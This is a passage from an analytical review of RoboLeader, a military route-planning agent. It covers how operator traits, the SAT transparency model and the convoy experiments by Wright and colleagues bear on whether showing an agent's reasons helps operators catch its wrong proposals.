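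Even these estimates may be too high, because the effects that stand out in small samples are often exaggerated by chance. The researchers also looked at many combinations of traits and outcomes. The imperfect-agent experiment had three traits and six outcomes, which makes 18 possible tests, not counting subgroup comparisons. If no trait had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result among the 18 would be about 60%. The gauge result and the effect of spatial ability on explosive devices are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect of spatial ability on finding insurgents in the imperfect-agent experiment was barely significant and would be weak evidence alone, but similar effects in two other experiments make it more credible.

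The main tests used each person's full scores for spatial ability and attentional control. This is better than sorting people into "high" and "low" groups, which can put people with nearly the same score in different groups. But the most quotable figures, such as 74% against 56%, come from comparing such groups.

The participants were also civilians with an hour's training. Chen and Barnes argue that those in the moving-target experiment resembled potential military operators in age and background before training. That makes them a reasonable sample for studying recruits, but selecting operators requires predicting how they will perform after months of practice. Practice might reduce the advantage of high spatial ability, for example if operators learn where on the screen to look and when. To find out, researchers would have to test recruits' spatial ability before training and measure their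 performance once they were experienced.

The attentional control questionnaire is even less suitable for selection. The participants had no reason to exaggerate, but a job applicant could falsely claim to concentrate well and switch tasks easily. A selection test would have to measure attention directly.

Changing the agent or its display looks more promising. In the imperfect-agent experiment, the kind of error RoboLeader made had a far larger effect than spatial ability did, both on finding insurgents (a partial eta squared of .57 against .10) and on routes (.82 against .18). A better display could also help every operator, including those already in the job. Chen and Terrence found that people with low spatial ability preferred visual alerts and people with high ability preferred vibrations, which suggests that operators might want different settings. Preferences are a poor guide to performance,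 though, so researchers would need to check that people do better with the alerts they like.

Chen and Barnes's account of attentional control suggests a simple improvement to test first, which is to play a sound whenever a new square appears on the map. If people with low attentional control do badly with a miss-prone agent because they fail to notice new squares, the sound should help them most. Researchers could run the 60% miss-prone condition with and without the sound, using far more than ten people. If the sound didn't change the gap between people with high and low attentional control, the gap would have some cause other than a failure to notice changes.

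## Why the findings led to a demand for transparency

A sound for every new square would tell operators that something had happened, but they would still have to judge whether RoboLeader had responded well. By 2014 the researchers wanted agents to show their plans, reasons and expected results to help operators judge this. They called this transparency, which *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defined as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

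Operators make the final decision because the agent does not know all of their goals. The agent will also raise false alarms and miss events. To catch a bad proposal, an operator has to compare it with the facts and aims behind it. The agent should therefore be transparent and show them, because an operator who can't see them has to plan the route again, and then the agent has saved no time.

This is a reasonable argument, but it is weakest on misses, the errors that did the most harm in the imperfect-agent experiment.

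### Authority and unstated goals

A commander may have goals that nobody has programmed into the agent, as well as information that it lacks. Barnes and colleagues point out that people know more about changes in strategy and the political effects of an action.

Unstated goals justify a human veto only where they could change the decision. Barnes and colleagues accept that an agent may keep a convoy's vehicles apart or avoid a collision without human approval, and that a missile defence system may act by itself once the operator no longer has time to override it. A veto is easier to justify when the agent is choosing a route through a town, because a commander can have many reasons for preferring one street to another and often has time to object.

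The power to veto a plan does little good if operators approve plans without noticing their flaws. The Army Research Laboratory's journal review of supervisory control describes a simulator study by Olson and Sarter in which the automation needed a pilot's consent before it acted. Pilots who were short of time often failed to detect conflicts before they consented, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

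### What it takes to catch an error

The imperfect-agent experiment gives some support for showing operators the reasons for route changes. Operators handled the false alarms almost perfectly, probably because the squares on the map showed them the reason for each necessary change.

Operators can catch some errors without knowing why RoboLeader chose a route. For instance, they can see that it crosses a hostile area. The reasons matter more when a plan looks sensible on the map but relies on a false assumption, such as that a road is still blocked.

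Misses are harder to deal with, because an agent can give reasons only for the proposals it makes. The harm that misses did in the experiment is therefore a better reason to show operators what the agent is tracking than to explain its proposals. Operators who can see what it is tracking can notice what it has left out.

The argument also depends on operators planning the route again when they can't see the agent's reasons, but they may simply accept it unchecked. Suppose an agent makes ten proposals in a mission, and an operator needs ten seconds to read and check the reasons for each, or 30 seconds to plan a route from scratch. Checking the reasons for all ten takes 100 seconds and planning every route again takes 300, while accepting them all takes almost no time. The 100 seconds of checking can catch one bad route if nine of the ten proposals are good, or four if only six are good. Reasons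 are therefore most useful when the agent is often wrong, or when a single bad route could lead to the loss of a vehicle.

According to the laboratory's review, an operator should overrule the machine only when the operator's own decision is more likely to be right. An operator who knows only the agent's overall reliability can't apply this rule well. If the operator plans correctly 80% of the time, the agent is right 90% of the time, and all its proposals look alike, the operator should never overrule it and would therefore accept every bad proposal. Seeing the agent's reasons helps because they can reveal which proposals are doubtful.

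### How reasons can distract or mislead

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload, because operators would have more to read and process. In a RoboLeader mission, this would take attention away from the search for insurgents. They suggested reducing the workload by having the agent calculate the chance of success, so that the operator doesn't have to, and by combining the information in a single graphic.

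At least one experiment found that extra information about reasons and predicted outcomes neither raised workload nor slowed people's responses. Barnes and colleagues describe the experiment, which tested IMPACT, a planning system for defending a base with robots in the air, on land and at sea. But participants were choosing between two plans in a simplified version of the system, so the result may not hold for someone who also has to search four videos.

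The progress bars in the moving-target experiment helped operators little, but this is only weak evidence against showing reasons, because the bars showed scores rather than reasons. RoboLeader also rated plans with the same calculations it used to make them, so the bars could not reveal a fault in those calculations. Reasons can have the same limitation. If a false report of a roadblock leads RoboLeader to choose a bad route, that report will also appear as the reason for the route, and operators can catch the error only if they have another source of information.

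People may also accept a bad plan because it comes with a reason. The laboratory's review discusses experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues with an aid for recognising targets. People who saw the aid's answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much, while those who made their own decision first tended to keep it even when the aid's answer was better. An operator who is given a reason along with a proposed route might likewise accept the route before looking at the map.

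Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. This wording may prevent some poor decisions, but the same effect lets whoever writes the message influence the operator's decision.

Showing people uncertainty can help them more than giving them an explanation. Chen and colleagues cite an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues in which a graphic of the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading helped people more than a single probability did, even when the probability came with the logic behind it.

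Some operators overrule a good agent for reasons that no explanation addresses. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants knew that an aid detected targets better than they did, yet 84% still tended to underuse it. The laboratory's review attributes such choices to a wish to keep control of the decision. Beck and colleagues reduced the underuse by combining performance feedback with practice scenarios, so training may help these operators even when explanations do not.

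### Where the demand came from

The documents only partly support the idea that the researchers saw operators struggle with RoboLeader's errors and concluded that the agent should explain its decisions. The RoboLeader reports of 2010 and 2011 include no condition in which the agent gave reasons for a route.

The laboratory's 2011 journal review already contained much of the case for transparency, drawn from other people's work. It described a Navy programme on autonomous vehicles in which some operators had questioned automated plans and found it hard to understand the reasons for them. It also listed John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 guidelines, which advised designers to show an automated system's purpose, its past performance and the intermediate results of its calculations, and to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

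The conclusion of the April 2012 article on the imperfect-agent experiment does not call for explanations, although the article would have been an obvious place to ask for transparency.

The first explicit link between RoboLeader and transparency seems to be a slide dated 4 February 2014. In *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, Hill, Chen and colleagues (2014) list the "Need for Transparency" among the implications of the RoboLeader findings, next to personnel selection and training, but do not say which finding implies it. The slide covers results on the truck chase, the convoy, workload, spatial ability and video games, but not the comparison of false alarms and misses. They also mention two projects on transparency and trust that were already under way.

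In the same month, *Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (Chen and Barnes, 2014) reviewed research on people who supervise several robots with an agent's help, including how they can keep their authority over decisions. In the abstract, Chen and Barnes identify trust and situation awareness as two key issues but do not mention transparency by name.

The report by Chen, Procci and colleagues followed in April and proposed a model to meet the demand for transparency. Work on it had begun in September 2013 with money from the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a Defense Department programme. The researchers built on Endsley's account of situation awareness and on Lee's later proposal that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance. They also used Rao and Georgeff's framework, which describes software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

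Chen and colleagues list both 2012 RoboLeader articles and the 2014 review among the model's sources, as "other relevant previous work", but do not say what they took from these papers. They cite studies by other groups to show that operators have trouble understanding agents. Their two worked examples are IMPACT and the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies infantry.

Official policy also favored transparency. Barnes and colleagues quote a 2012 Defense Department directive that requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give traceable feedback on the system's status. RoboLeader only planned routes, but a laboratory working for the Army had reason to expect similar requirements for other agents.

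Later publications link RoboLeader more closely to transparency. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that operators need to be aware of the agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes as well as their surroundings. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews projects in support of the transparency model, including one on an agent with several subordinate robots. But the convoy reasoning experiments cannot have inspired the model, because Wright and colleagues date them from October 2014 to September 2016.

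The demand for transparency came largely from earlier research on trust and situation awareness, so RoboLeader played a modest part in it. The early RoboLeader experiments gave the researchers examples of the difficulty of supervising an agent, and the later ones let them test a remedy.

### The three levels of transparency

The model, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), sorts the information an agent can show into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, including the chance of success or failure and the uncertainty of the prediction.

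The levels resemble the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness, but they concern the agent instead of the whole situation. They also don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

The invented messages below show what each level could add to a RoboLeader proposal. Suppose an urgent request to visit the market arrives in an intelligence message at 10:45, and RoboLeader proposes diverting robot 3.

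| Level | Message | Error it could help catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goal and plan | "Send robot 3 to the market, then on to its original destination." | A needless diversion, if the map shows no urgent area at the market or a robot has just searched it |
| 2: reasoning | "Robot 1 is closer, but a roadblock reported at 10:05 is in its way." | A choice based on a false or outdated fact, if robot 1's video shows that the road is now clear |
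| 3: outcome and uncertainty | "Arrival in 4 to 7 minutes. Six streets on robot 3's old route will go unsearched." | A plan that reaches its goal at too high a price, if those streets matter more than a quick visit |

RoboLeader's early proposals, which appeared as routes on the map, already provided much of Level 1. Level 2 would have given the operator RoboLeader's reasons for choosing one robot over another. These reasons can be shown graphically. Kilgore and Voshell, whose ideas Chen and colleagues discuss, proposed drawing a vehicle larger the sooner it could reach the target, and fainter the less suitable it was for the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had not chosen the closest vehicle. Such symbols could appear on the map, which would avoid the extra display that may have made the progress bars less useful.

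A Level 3 message would show the operator how much of the old route was left unsearched because of an urgent visit. Without it, the operator would have to compare the old and new routes street by street.

The example gives the arrival time as a range because Chen and colleagues advise considering ranges instead of single probabilities, which people easily misread. For instance, an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

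All three levels are meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability. Chen and colleagues point out that operators should trust an agent less if transparency reveals that it is unreliable. A good display should therefore lead operators to accept more of the agent's correct plans and reject more of its wrong ones. An operator who rejects a wrong plan may still replace it with another bad one, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate kind of error.

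In 2017, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that people in experiments with IMPACT and the Autonomous Squad Member performed better with more transparent agents and considered them more trustworthy. The better performance supports the model, but the higher trust supports it only if the agents deserved that trust.

None of the three messages would appear if RoboLeader missed the request to visit the market. A permanent Level 1 display could help, such as a list of the hostile and urgent areas RoboLeader had taken into account. An operator who saw three areas on the list and four squares on the map would know that RoboLeader had overlooked one. But the operator would still have to compare the two, which is easy to forget while searching four videos.

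## What happened when RoboLeader showed its reasons

Wright and colleagues ran two convoy experiments, with 60 participants each, to test whether seeing an agent's reasons helps an operator catch its mistakes. RoboLeader gave some operators only a recommendation, others a recommendation with a short reason, and the rest a recommendation with a reason and the age of the information behind it. The messages differed only within Level 2 of the transparency model, which covers the agent's reasoning.

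In the first experiment, operators who saw a short reason accepted about a third as many bad proposals as those who saw none. Adding the age of the information to the reason undid most of this gain. In the second experiment, the map showed the hazards on both routes, and the reasons made little difference.

### The convoy and the three messages

Each operator commanded the same kind of three-vehicle convoy as in the convoy assistance experiment and completed three missions of about 30 minutes each. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic, an icon appeared on the map and RoboLeader proposed a different route. This happened six times per mission, and two of the proposals were wrong. Each operator therefore made 18 decisions, and should have accepted 12 proposals and rejected six.

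Operators had the information they needed to decide correctly without RoboLeader. Their command sent them text messages saying whether a hazard on the current route was real or had cleared. Each mission contained 12 of these updates, two of which meant that the operator should overrule RoboLeader. But the same window showed messages for other units, and a new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Operators also had to answer questions from command and click on hostile people who appeared among civilians and friendly soldiers in the vehicles' video.

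False alarms were harder to catch here than in the imperfect-agent experiment, where a coloured square appeared on the map only if an event was real. In the convoy, the icon appeared for both current and cleared hazards, so the operator had to connect it with the right message from command.

In the first experiment, the one-route experiment, icons showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. The researchers told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the current one. In the two-route experiment, icons showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons covered every icon and how heavily it had weighed each one. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of message, and each person saw the same kind in all three missions.

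| Message | One-route experiment | Two-route experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | A notice recommending a new route | The same notice |
| Short reason | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" | "Recommend revise convoy route: Potential IED (H), Potential Sniper (M), Dense Fog (L)" |
| Reason with time | The short reason followed by "TOR: 1" | The short reason with a time after each hazard, such as 1, 2 and 4 hours |

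An IED is an improvised explosive device. H, M and L stand for a high, medium or low weight in RoboLeader's decision. "TOR" stands for time of report, and the number is how many hours ago RoboLeader received the information.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

An operator could err by accepting a wrong proposal, scored from 0 to 6, or by rejecting a right one, scored from 0 to 12. Subtracting both scores from 18 gives the number of correct decisions. In the two-route experiment, for example, operators who saw short reasons accepted 0.90 wrong proposals and rejected 3.80 right ones on average, so they averaged 18 − 0.90 − 3.80 = 13.30 correct decisions.

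Someone who accepted every RoboLeader proposal without reading it would make 12 correct decisions, so a score of 13 or 14 is only slightly better.

Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how often participants wrongly accepted RoboLeader's suggestions, which is more direct than the earlier method of counting clicks on video pictures. They also timed each decision, reasoning that a quick wrong acceptance suggests complacency and a slow one suggests an honest mistake.

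Even so, a wrong acceptance in the one-route experiment could be a sensible precaution. Participants knew that the proposed route was at least as safe as the current one. If they could not remember whether command had cleared a hazard, accepting the detour was the safer choice, because rejecting it might lead the convoy to a bomb. The score counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, although in the field a needless detour would usually do far less harm.

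### Results of the two experiments

The table gives the mean for each group of 20. The trust questionnaire runs from 12 to 84, with higher scores for more trust.

| Measure | One route, no reason | One route, short reason | One route, reason with time | Two routes, no reason | Two routes, short reason | Two routes, reason with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
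| Right proposals rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Trust | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Threats found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
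| False reports of threats | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

Some of the one-route figures are inconsistent. The two error scores for the group without reasons imply 13.90 correct decisions, but the published mean is 14.10. When Wright and colleagues compare the two experiments later in their report, they give lower numbers of wrong rejections for the one-route groups (0.75, 0.93 and 0.34) than they gave earlier. The discrepancies are small and do not change which group did best.

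### A short reason helped when the map showed one route

In the one-route experiment, operators given no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong proposals. Those given a short reason accepted about a fifth, a statistically significant difference (p = .001). Only two of the 20 people given no reasons accepted none of the wrong proposals, compared with nine of those given a short reason. Across the whole experiment, eight people accepted all six wrong proposals, and six of those eight people were given no reasons.

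The short reason may have helped because it named the hazard behind RoboLeader's proposal. An operator who read "Potential IED" could look for what command had said about the bomb. A recommendation without a reason gave no such cue, although operators who looked for the hazard could find it marked by an icon on the map.

There was little sign that short reasons made operators more suspicious of every proposal. On average, operators with short reasons rejected 2.11 more wrong proposals than operators without reasons did, but only 0.25 more right ones, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the 0.25 is real, short reasons would do more harm than good only if wrongly rejecting a proposal were over eight times as harmful as wrongly accepting one. That could be true where a wrong rejection means driving into a bomb, so designers would want a more precise estimate of this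 increase.

The gain in correct decisions was less certain. Operators given short reasons averaged 15.70 correct decisions, compared with 14.10 for those given none (p = .053). The result was less clear partly because 12 of the 18 proposals were right, and nearly everyone accepted most of those whatever the message said.

When RoboLeader added the time of the report, wrong acceptances rose from 1.14 to 2.65 (p = .016). Wright and colleagues had predicted this rise before the experiment, so it is less likely to be a chance result that they noticed afterwards. Their 2016 paper on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong) reported that performance also decreased as reasoning became more transparent. In the full report, however, the fall from 15.70 to 14.70 correct decisions was not statistically reliable.

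The most detailed message was therefore worse than the short one at keeping operators from accepting wrong proposals, but probably no worse than giving no reasons. Operators who saw the most detailed message, which included the time, accepted an average of 0.6 fewer wrong proposals than those who saw no reasons. With 20 people per group and such varied scores, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in either direction.

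### More knowledge of the routes led to more rejections

In the two-route experiment, the kind of message had no reliable effect on wrong acceptances, wrong rejections or correct decisions. Operators who were shown no reasons accepted only one wrong proposal on average, so explanations could have prevented few wrong acceptances. Nine, eight and eight people in the three groups accepted no wrong proposals.

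A short reason seems to have had a larger effect in the one-route experiment, where it prevented 2.11 wrong acceptances per person, than in the two-route experiment, where it prevented 0.10. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Among operators who were given no reasons, those in the two-route experiment rejected 2.25 more wrong proposals than those in the one-route experiment, but also 2.90 more right ones. They were less deferential, but not better at telling good proposals from bad. Wright and colleagues nevertheless describe how rarely these operators accepted wrong proposals as strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings can reduce complacency.

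The total number of rejections also shows this. Operators should have rejected six of the 18 proposals. In the one-route experiment, operators given no reasons rejected about 3.6, and those given short reasons rejected almost exactly six, though not always the right six. In the two-route experiment, both groups rejected nearly nine. They had seen hazards on RoboLeader's proposed route, and this may have been enough to make many of them stay on the old one.

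The two-route decision was also harder. An operator with one route on the map had to find out whether a single hazard was still there. With two routes, the operator might have to decide whether fog and a possible sniper on one road were worse than a possible bomb on the other. Operators took three to five seconds longer to decide, yet made fewer correct decisions. For the groups with short reasons, the drop in correct decisions from the one-route to the two-route experiment was large and statistically significant (p = .003).

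In the two-route experiment, RoboLeader gave operators short reasons showing how it had weighed each hazard, but these did not make their decisions more accurate. Perhaps a list of high, medium and low weights did not help them judge whether the weights were right. Operators also had to add up the hazards on each route themselves. A message comparing the routes directly, such as "The new route avoids a bomb but passes a possible sniper," might have been more useful.

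Comparisons between the experiments are limited because the researchers ran them one after the other with different people, instead of randomly assigning participants to see one route or two. The reasons were also longer in the two-route experiment. The cleanest comparison is between the groups that saw no reasons, since they received the same notice from RoboLeader in both experiments and differed mainly in what their maps showed.

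### Decision times are hard to interpret

Showing reasons did not slow operators down in the one-route experiment, where every group took about eight seconds per decision. In the two-route experiment, decisions took 12.5 seconds with either kind of reason and 10.9 seconds without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The timing of wrong acceptances gives no consistent sign of complacency. In the one-route experiment, operators with short reasons took an average of 6.1 seconds to make these mistakes, compared with about eight seconds in the other two groups. If quick mistakes reveal complacency, the people who made the fewest wrong acceptances were the most complacent when they made them. In the two-route experiment, operators with short reasons were the slowest, averaging 14.4 seconds compared with about 12 seconds for the other messages. These averages come from only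 11 to 18 people per group, because the others made no such mistakes.

Wright and colleagues also treat a faster decision as better performance when the score is good, and as a possible sign of complacency when the score is poor. Either interpretation may be right in a particular case, but because the score determines which one they choose, the times add little to what the scores already show.

A record of where operators looked before each decision would be more informative. An operator who accepted a bad route without reading command's messages was probably deferring to RoboLeader, while one who read them first had misunderstood or misjudged them.

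### Workload, eye movements and situation awareness

The researchers did not find the increase in workload they expected. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the messages in either experiment, though in both they were lowest for operators who saw the most detailed message.

The eye-tracking data also showed no sign of extra work. Neither the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) nor their length differed reliably between the groups in either experiment, and the average fixation lasted a little over a quarter of a second. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and in the two-route experiment they averaged 3.77 mm without reasons and about 3.45 mm with them (p = .045). This suggests that reasons made the task easier, but pupil size also varies from person to person, and each group had only 17 or 18 people with usable data.

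The simulation limits these results because it paused the mission after an operator acknowledged a proposal and resumed only when the operator accepted or rejected it. Operators could therefore study a long message without missing a hostile person. In a moving vehicle, nobody would be watching the street while the operator read, and RoboLeader's reasons might well reduce the number of threats found.

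There may have been such a drawback in the two-route experiment, even with the pause. Operators with the most detailed message found 40.3 threats, compared with 47.7 for those with short reasons (p = .052). In the one-route experiment, the three groups found almost the same number. Operators with short reasons in that experiment made fewer false reports of threats than those without reasons (16.4 against 20.8), but this benefit did not appear in the two-route experiment.

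To measure situation awareness, the researchers sent operators 18 questions per mission as messages from command. The mission continued during the questions, and the screen no longer went blank. Six questions were about the surroundings, six about the reasons for the operators' choices, and six about what would happen to the convoy next. Scores could be negative, so they are useful only for comparing groups.

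In the one-route experiment, operators who saw the time of the report were the most aware of their surroundings, scoring 3.85 compared with 0.10 for those with short reasons (p = .019). They also made the best predictions, scoring 6.15 compared with 3.85 for those with short reasons and 1.90 for those without reasons. Understanding did not differ reliably. In the two-route experiment, none of the three scores differed reliably between messages, so reasons did not generally improve situation awareness.

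The result for surroundings is surprising because these operators accepted more wrong proposals than the group with short reasons. Wright and colleagues suggest that the operators neglected the route decisions to watch the surroundings. This would explain both results, but the operators spent slightly longer on each route decision than the other groups and did not find more threats.

### Trust was lowest where operators made the best decisions

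In the one-route experiment, operators who saw short reasons made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Their trust ratings were significantly lower than those of operators who also saw the time (p = .029), but not significantly lower than those of operators who saw no reasons. Their usability ratings were lower than those of both other groups.

A third of RoboLeader's proposals were wrong, and the short reasons probably helped operators notice, so the operators' lower trust may have been better calibrated. A developer who chose the display that operators said they trusted most would have picked the one that included the time, and operators would have accepted more mistakes.

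A questionnaire score cannot show whether operators trusted RoboLeader the right amount. An operator who scored 54 out of 84 might have believed that RoboLeader was right half the time or nine times out of ten. The researchers could have asked operators to estimate what share of its proposals were correct and compared the answers with the true figure of two-thirds.

In the two-route experiment, trust was nearly the same in all three groups. It was lower than in the one-route experiment, reliably so for operators who saw no reasons and those who saw the time. The lower trust fits the readiness of operators in this experiment to reject proposals. They had more facts with which to question RoboLeader, and often did so when it was right.

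### Why the time of the report may have done harm

Wright and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why operators wrongly accepted proposals more often when RoboLeader added the time. Operators may have had too much information to handle, or they may not have known how to interpret the time. A third possibility is that the time made bad proposals sound more convincing.

Wright and colleagues reported evidence for overload in their 2016 paper on workload, where increased effort was associated with more complacent behaviour. In their 2017 paper on eye movements, they concluded that operators given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most detailed reasons were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

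But the one-route message grew by only a short label and a number. The operators who saw it did not report more effort than the others. Compared with the group given short reasons, they reported less time pressure and frustration and answered more questions about their surroundings correctly, which is the opposite of what would be expected from overloaded people.

The two-route experiment is also evidence against overload. Its most detailed message had several hazards, weights and times, so the researchers expected operators to accept more wrong proposals than in the one-route experiment. Operators accepted fewer, 1.50 compared with 2.65. Operators also found fewer threats, which is the best evidence that this longer message was a burden, but that burden cannot explain what happened with the much shorter message.

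The ambiguity of the report time is a better explanation. The researchers told participants what the time meant but not how to use it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If RoboLeader proposes a detour because of a bomb reported six hours ago, one operator may reject the detour because the report seems out of date, while another may reason that a bomb can stay in place for days. Both views are plausible, but command's latest message is a better basis for deciding, and thinking about the report's age could draw an operator's attention away from that message.

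If the time was ambiguous, some people should have used it better than others, and there are signs that they did. In the one-route experiment, six of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly were in the group that saw the time. In the two-route experiment, three of the four perfect scores came from that group. If the message made no difference, that group would have at least nine of the 16 perfect scores about one time in 20. Nobody predicted this pattern, so it is only weak evidence that the time was useful to people who found a good way to interpret it.

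In the one-route experiment, operators who saw short reasons accepted far fewer wrong proposals than those who saw none, which does not fit the idea that any explanation makes a bad proposal more persuasive. Showing the time of a report could still have that effect, because "one hour ago" may make the report sound fresh and reliable even when command has since cleared the hazard. If so, operators should have accepted wrong proposals most often when the report was recent, but the published results do not separate recent reports from old ones.

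An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by adding two groups to the one-route design. One group would see the time and receive clear instructions on how to use it. The other would see a meaningless message number of the same length. If ambiguity caused the harm, the instructions should remove it. If the length of the message caused it, the meaningless number should do as much harm as the time. If the time was misleadingly persuasive, the harm should occur mostly with proposals based on recent reports.

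In their 2017 summary, Barnes and colleagues concluded that succinct explanations reduced misuse of the agent, while superfluous information hurt performance. The one-route results broadly support the first conclusion. But calling the time of a report "superfluous" is questionable, because a report's age often matters in the field and the experiment left operators to guess its significance.

### Which operators gained from the reasons

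Participants took the spatial tests and attentional control questionnaire from the earlier studies. They also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while judging whether sentences made sense, and completed a questionnaire on attitudes to automation, meant to measure their potential for complacency.

In the one-route experiment, people who did well on the cube test made more correct decisions overall. Their advantage was large among operators shown short reasons and absent in the other two groups. However, a direct test did not establish that the advantage depended on the message, and only seven of the people shown short reasons scored in the lower half on the cube test. If the advantage did depend on the message, it could be because people with good spatial skills were better at connecting a stated reason with the map.

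In the two-route experiment, scores on the spatial orientation test predicted correct decisions, but scores on the cube test did not. People with higher attentional control also made more correct decisions, though the result was borderline (p = .051). People with lower working memory scores accepted more wrong proposals, which makes sense because operators had to remember messages about several hazards on two roads.

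Scores on the complacency questionnaire did not predict anything important in the one-route experiment. In the two-route experiment, people with low complacency potential rejected more of the wrong proposals (p = .008). This difference appeared only among operators who received reasons, which might mean that reasons help people who are inclined to check. Again, a direct test did not confirm that the reasons were responsible.

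Another result raises doubts about what this questionnaire measures. People with high complacency potential should trust an agent too much and accept too many of its proposals. In the two-route experiment, they trusted RoboLeader less than others did. They rejected more of its correct proposals and also accepted more of its wrong ones, which looks more like difficulty with the task than excessive deference.

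These findings are a weak basis for deciding which display to give each person. The traits that predicted good decisions changed from one experiment to the next, and with so many tests, some of the results are probably due to chance.

### Other studies of transparency

Evidence from other studies generally favours transparency, but it also leaves unclear how much an agent should show. Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, reviewed five early studies that varied how much an agent revealed, and found that information about its reasoning generally brought improvements. The review included the RoboLeader work, so it is not independent support. *When more is less* describes an experiment with 48 participants in which the transparency of an agent in a partly automated car affected how long drivers took to regain control and how well they kept their lane. The time of the report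 seemed to help some RoboLeader operators and mislead others, so it might help to let each person choose how much to see. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but those who could choose the level were no more accurate than those with a fixed one.
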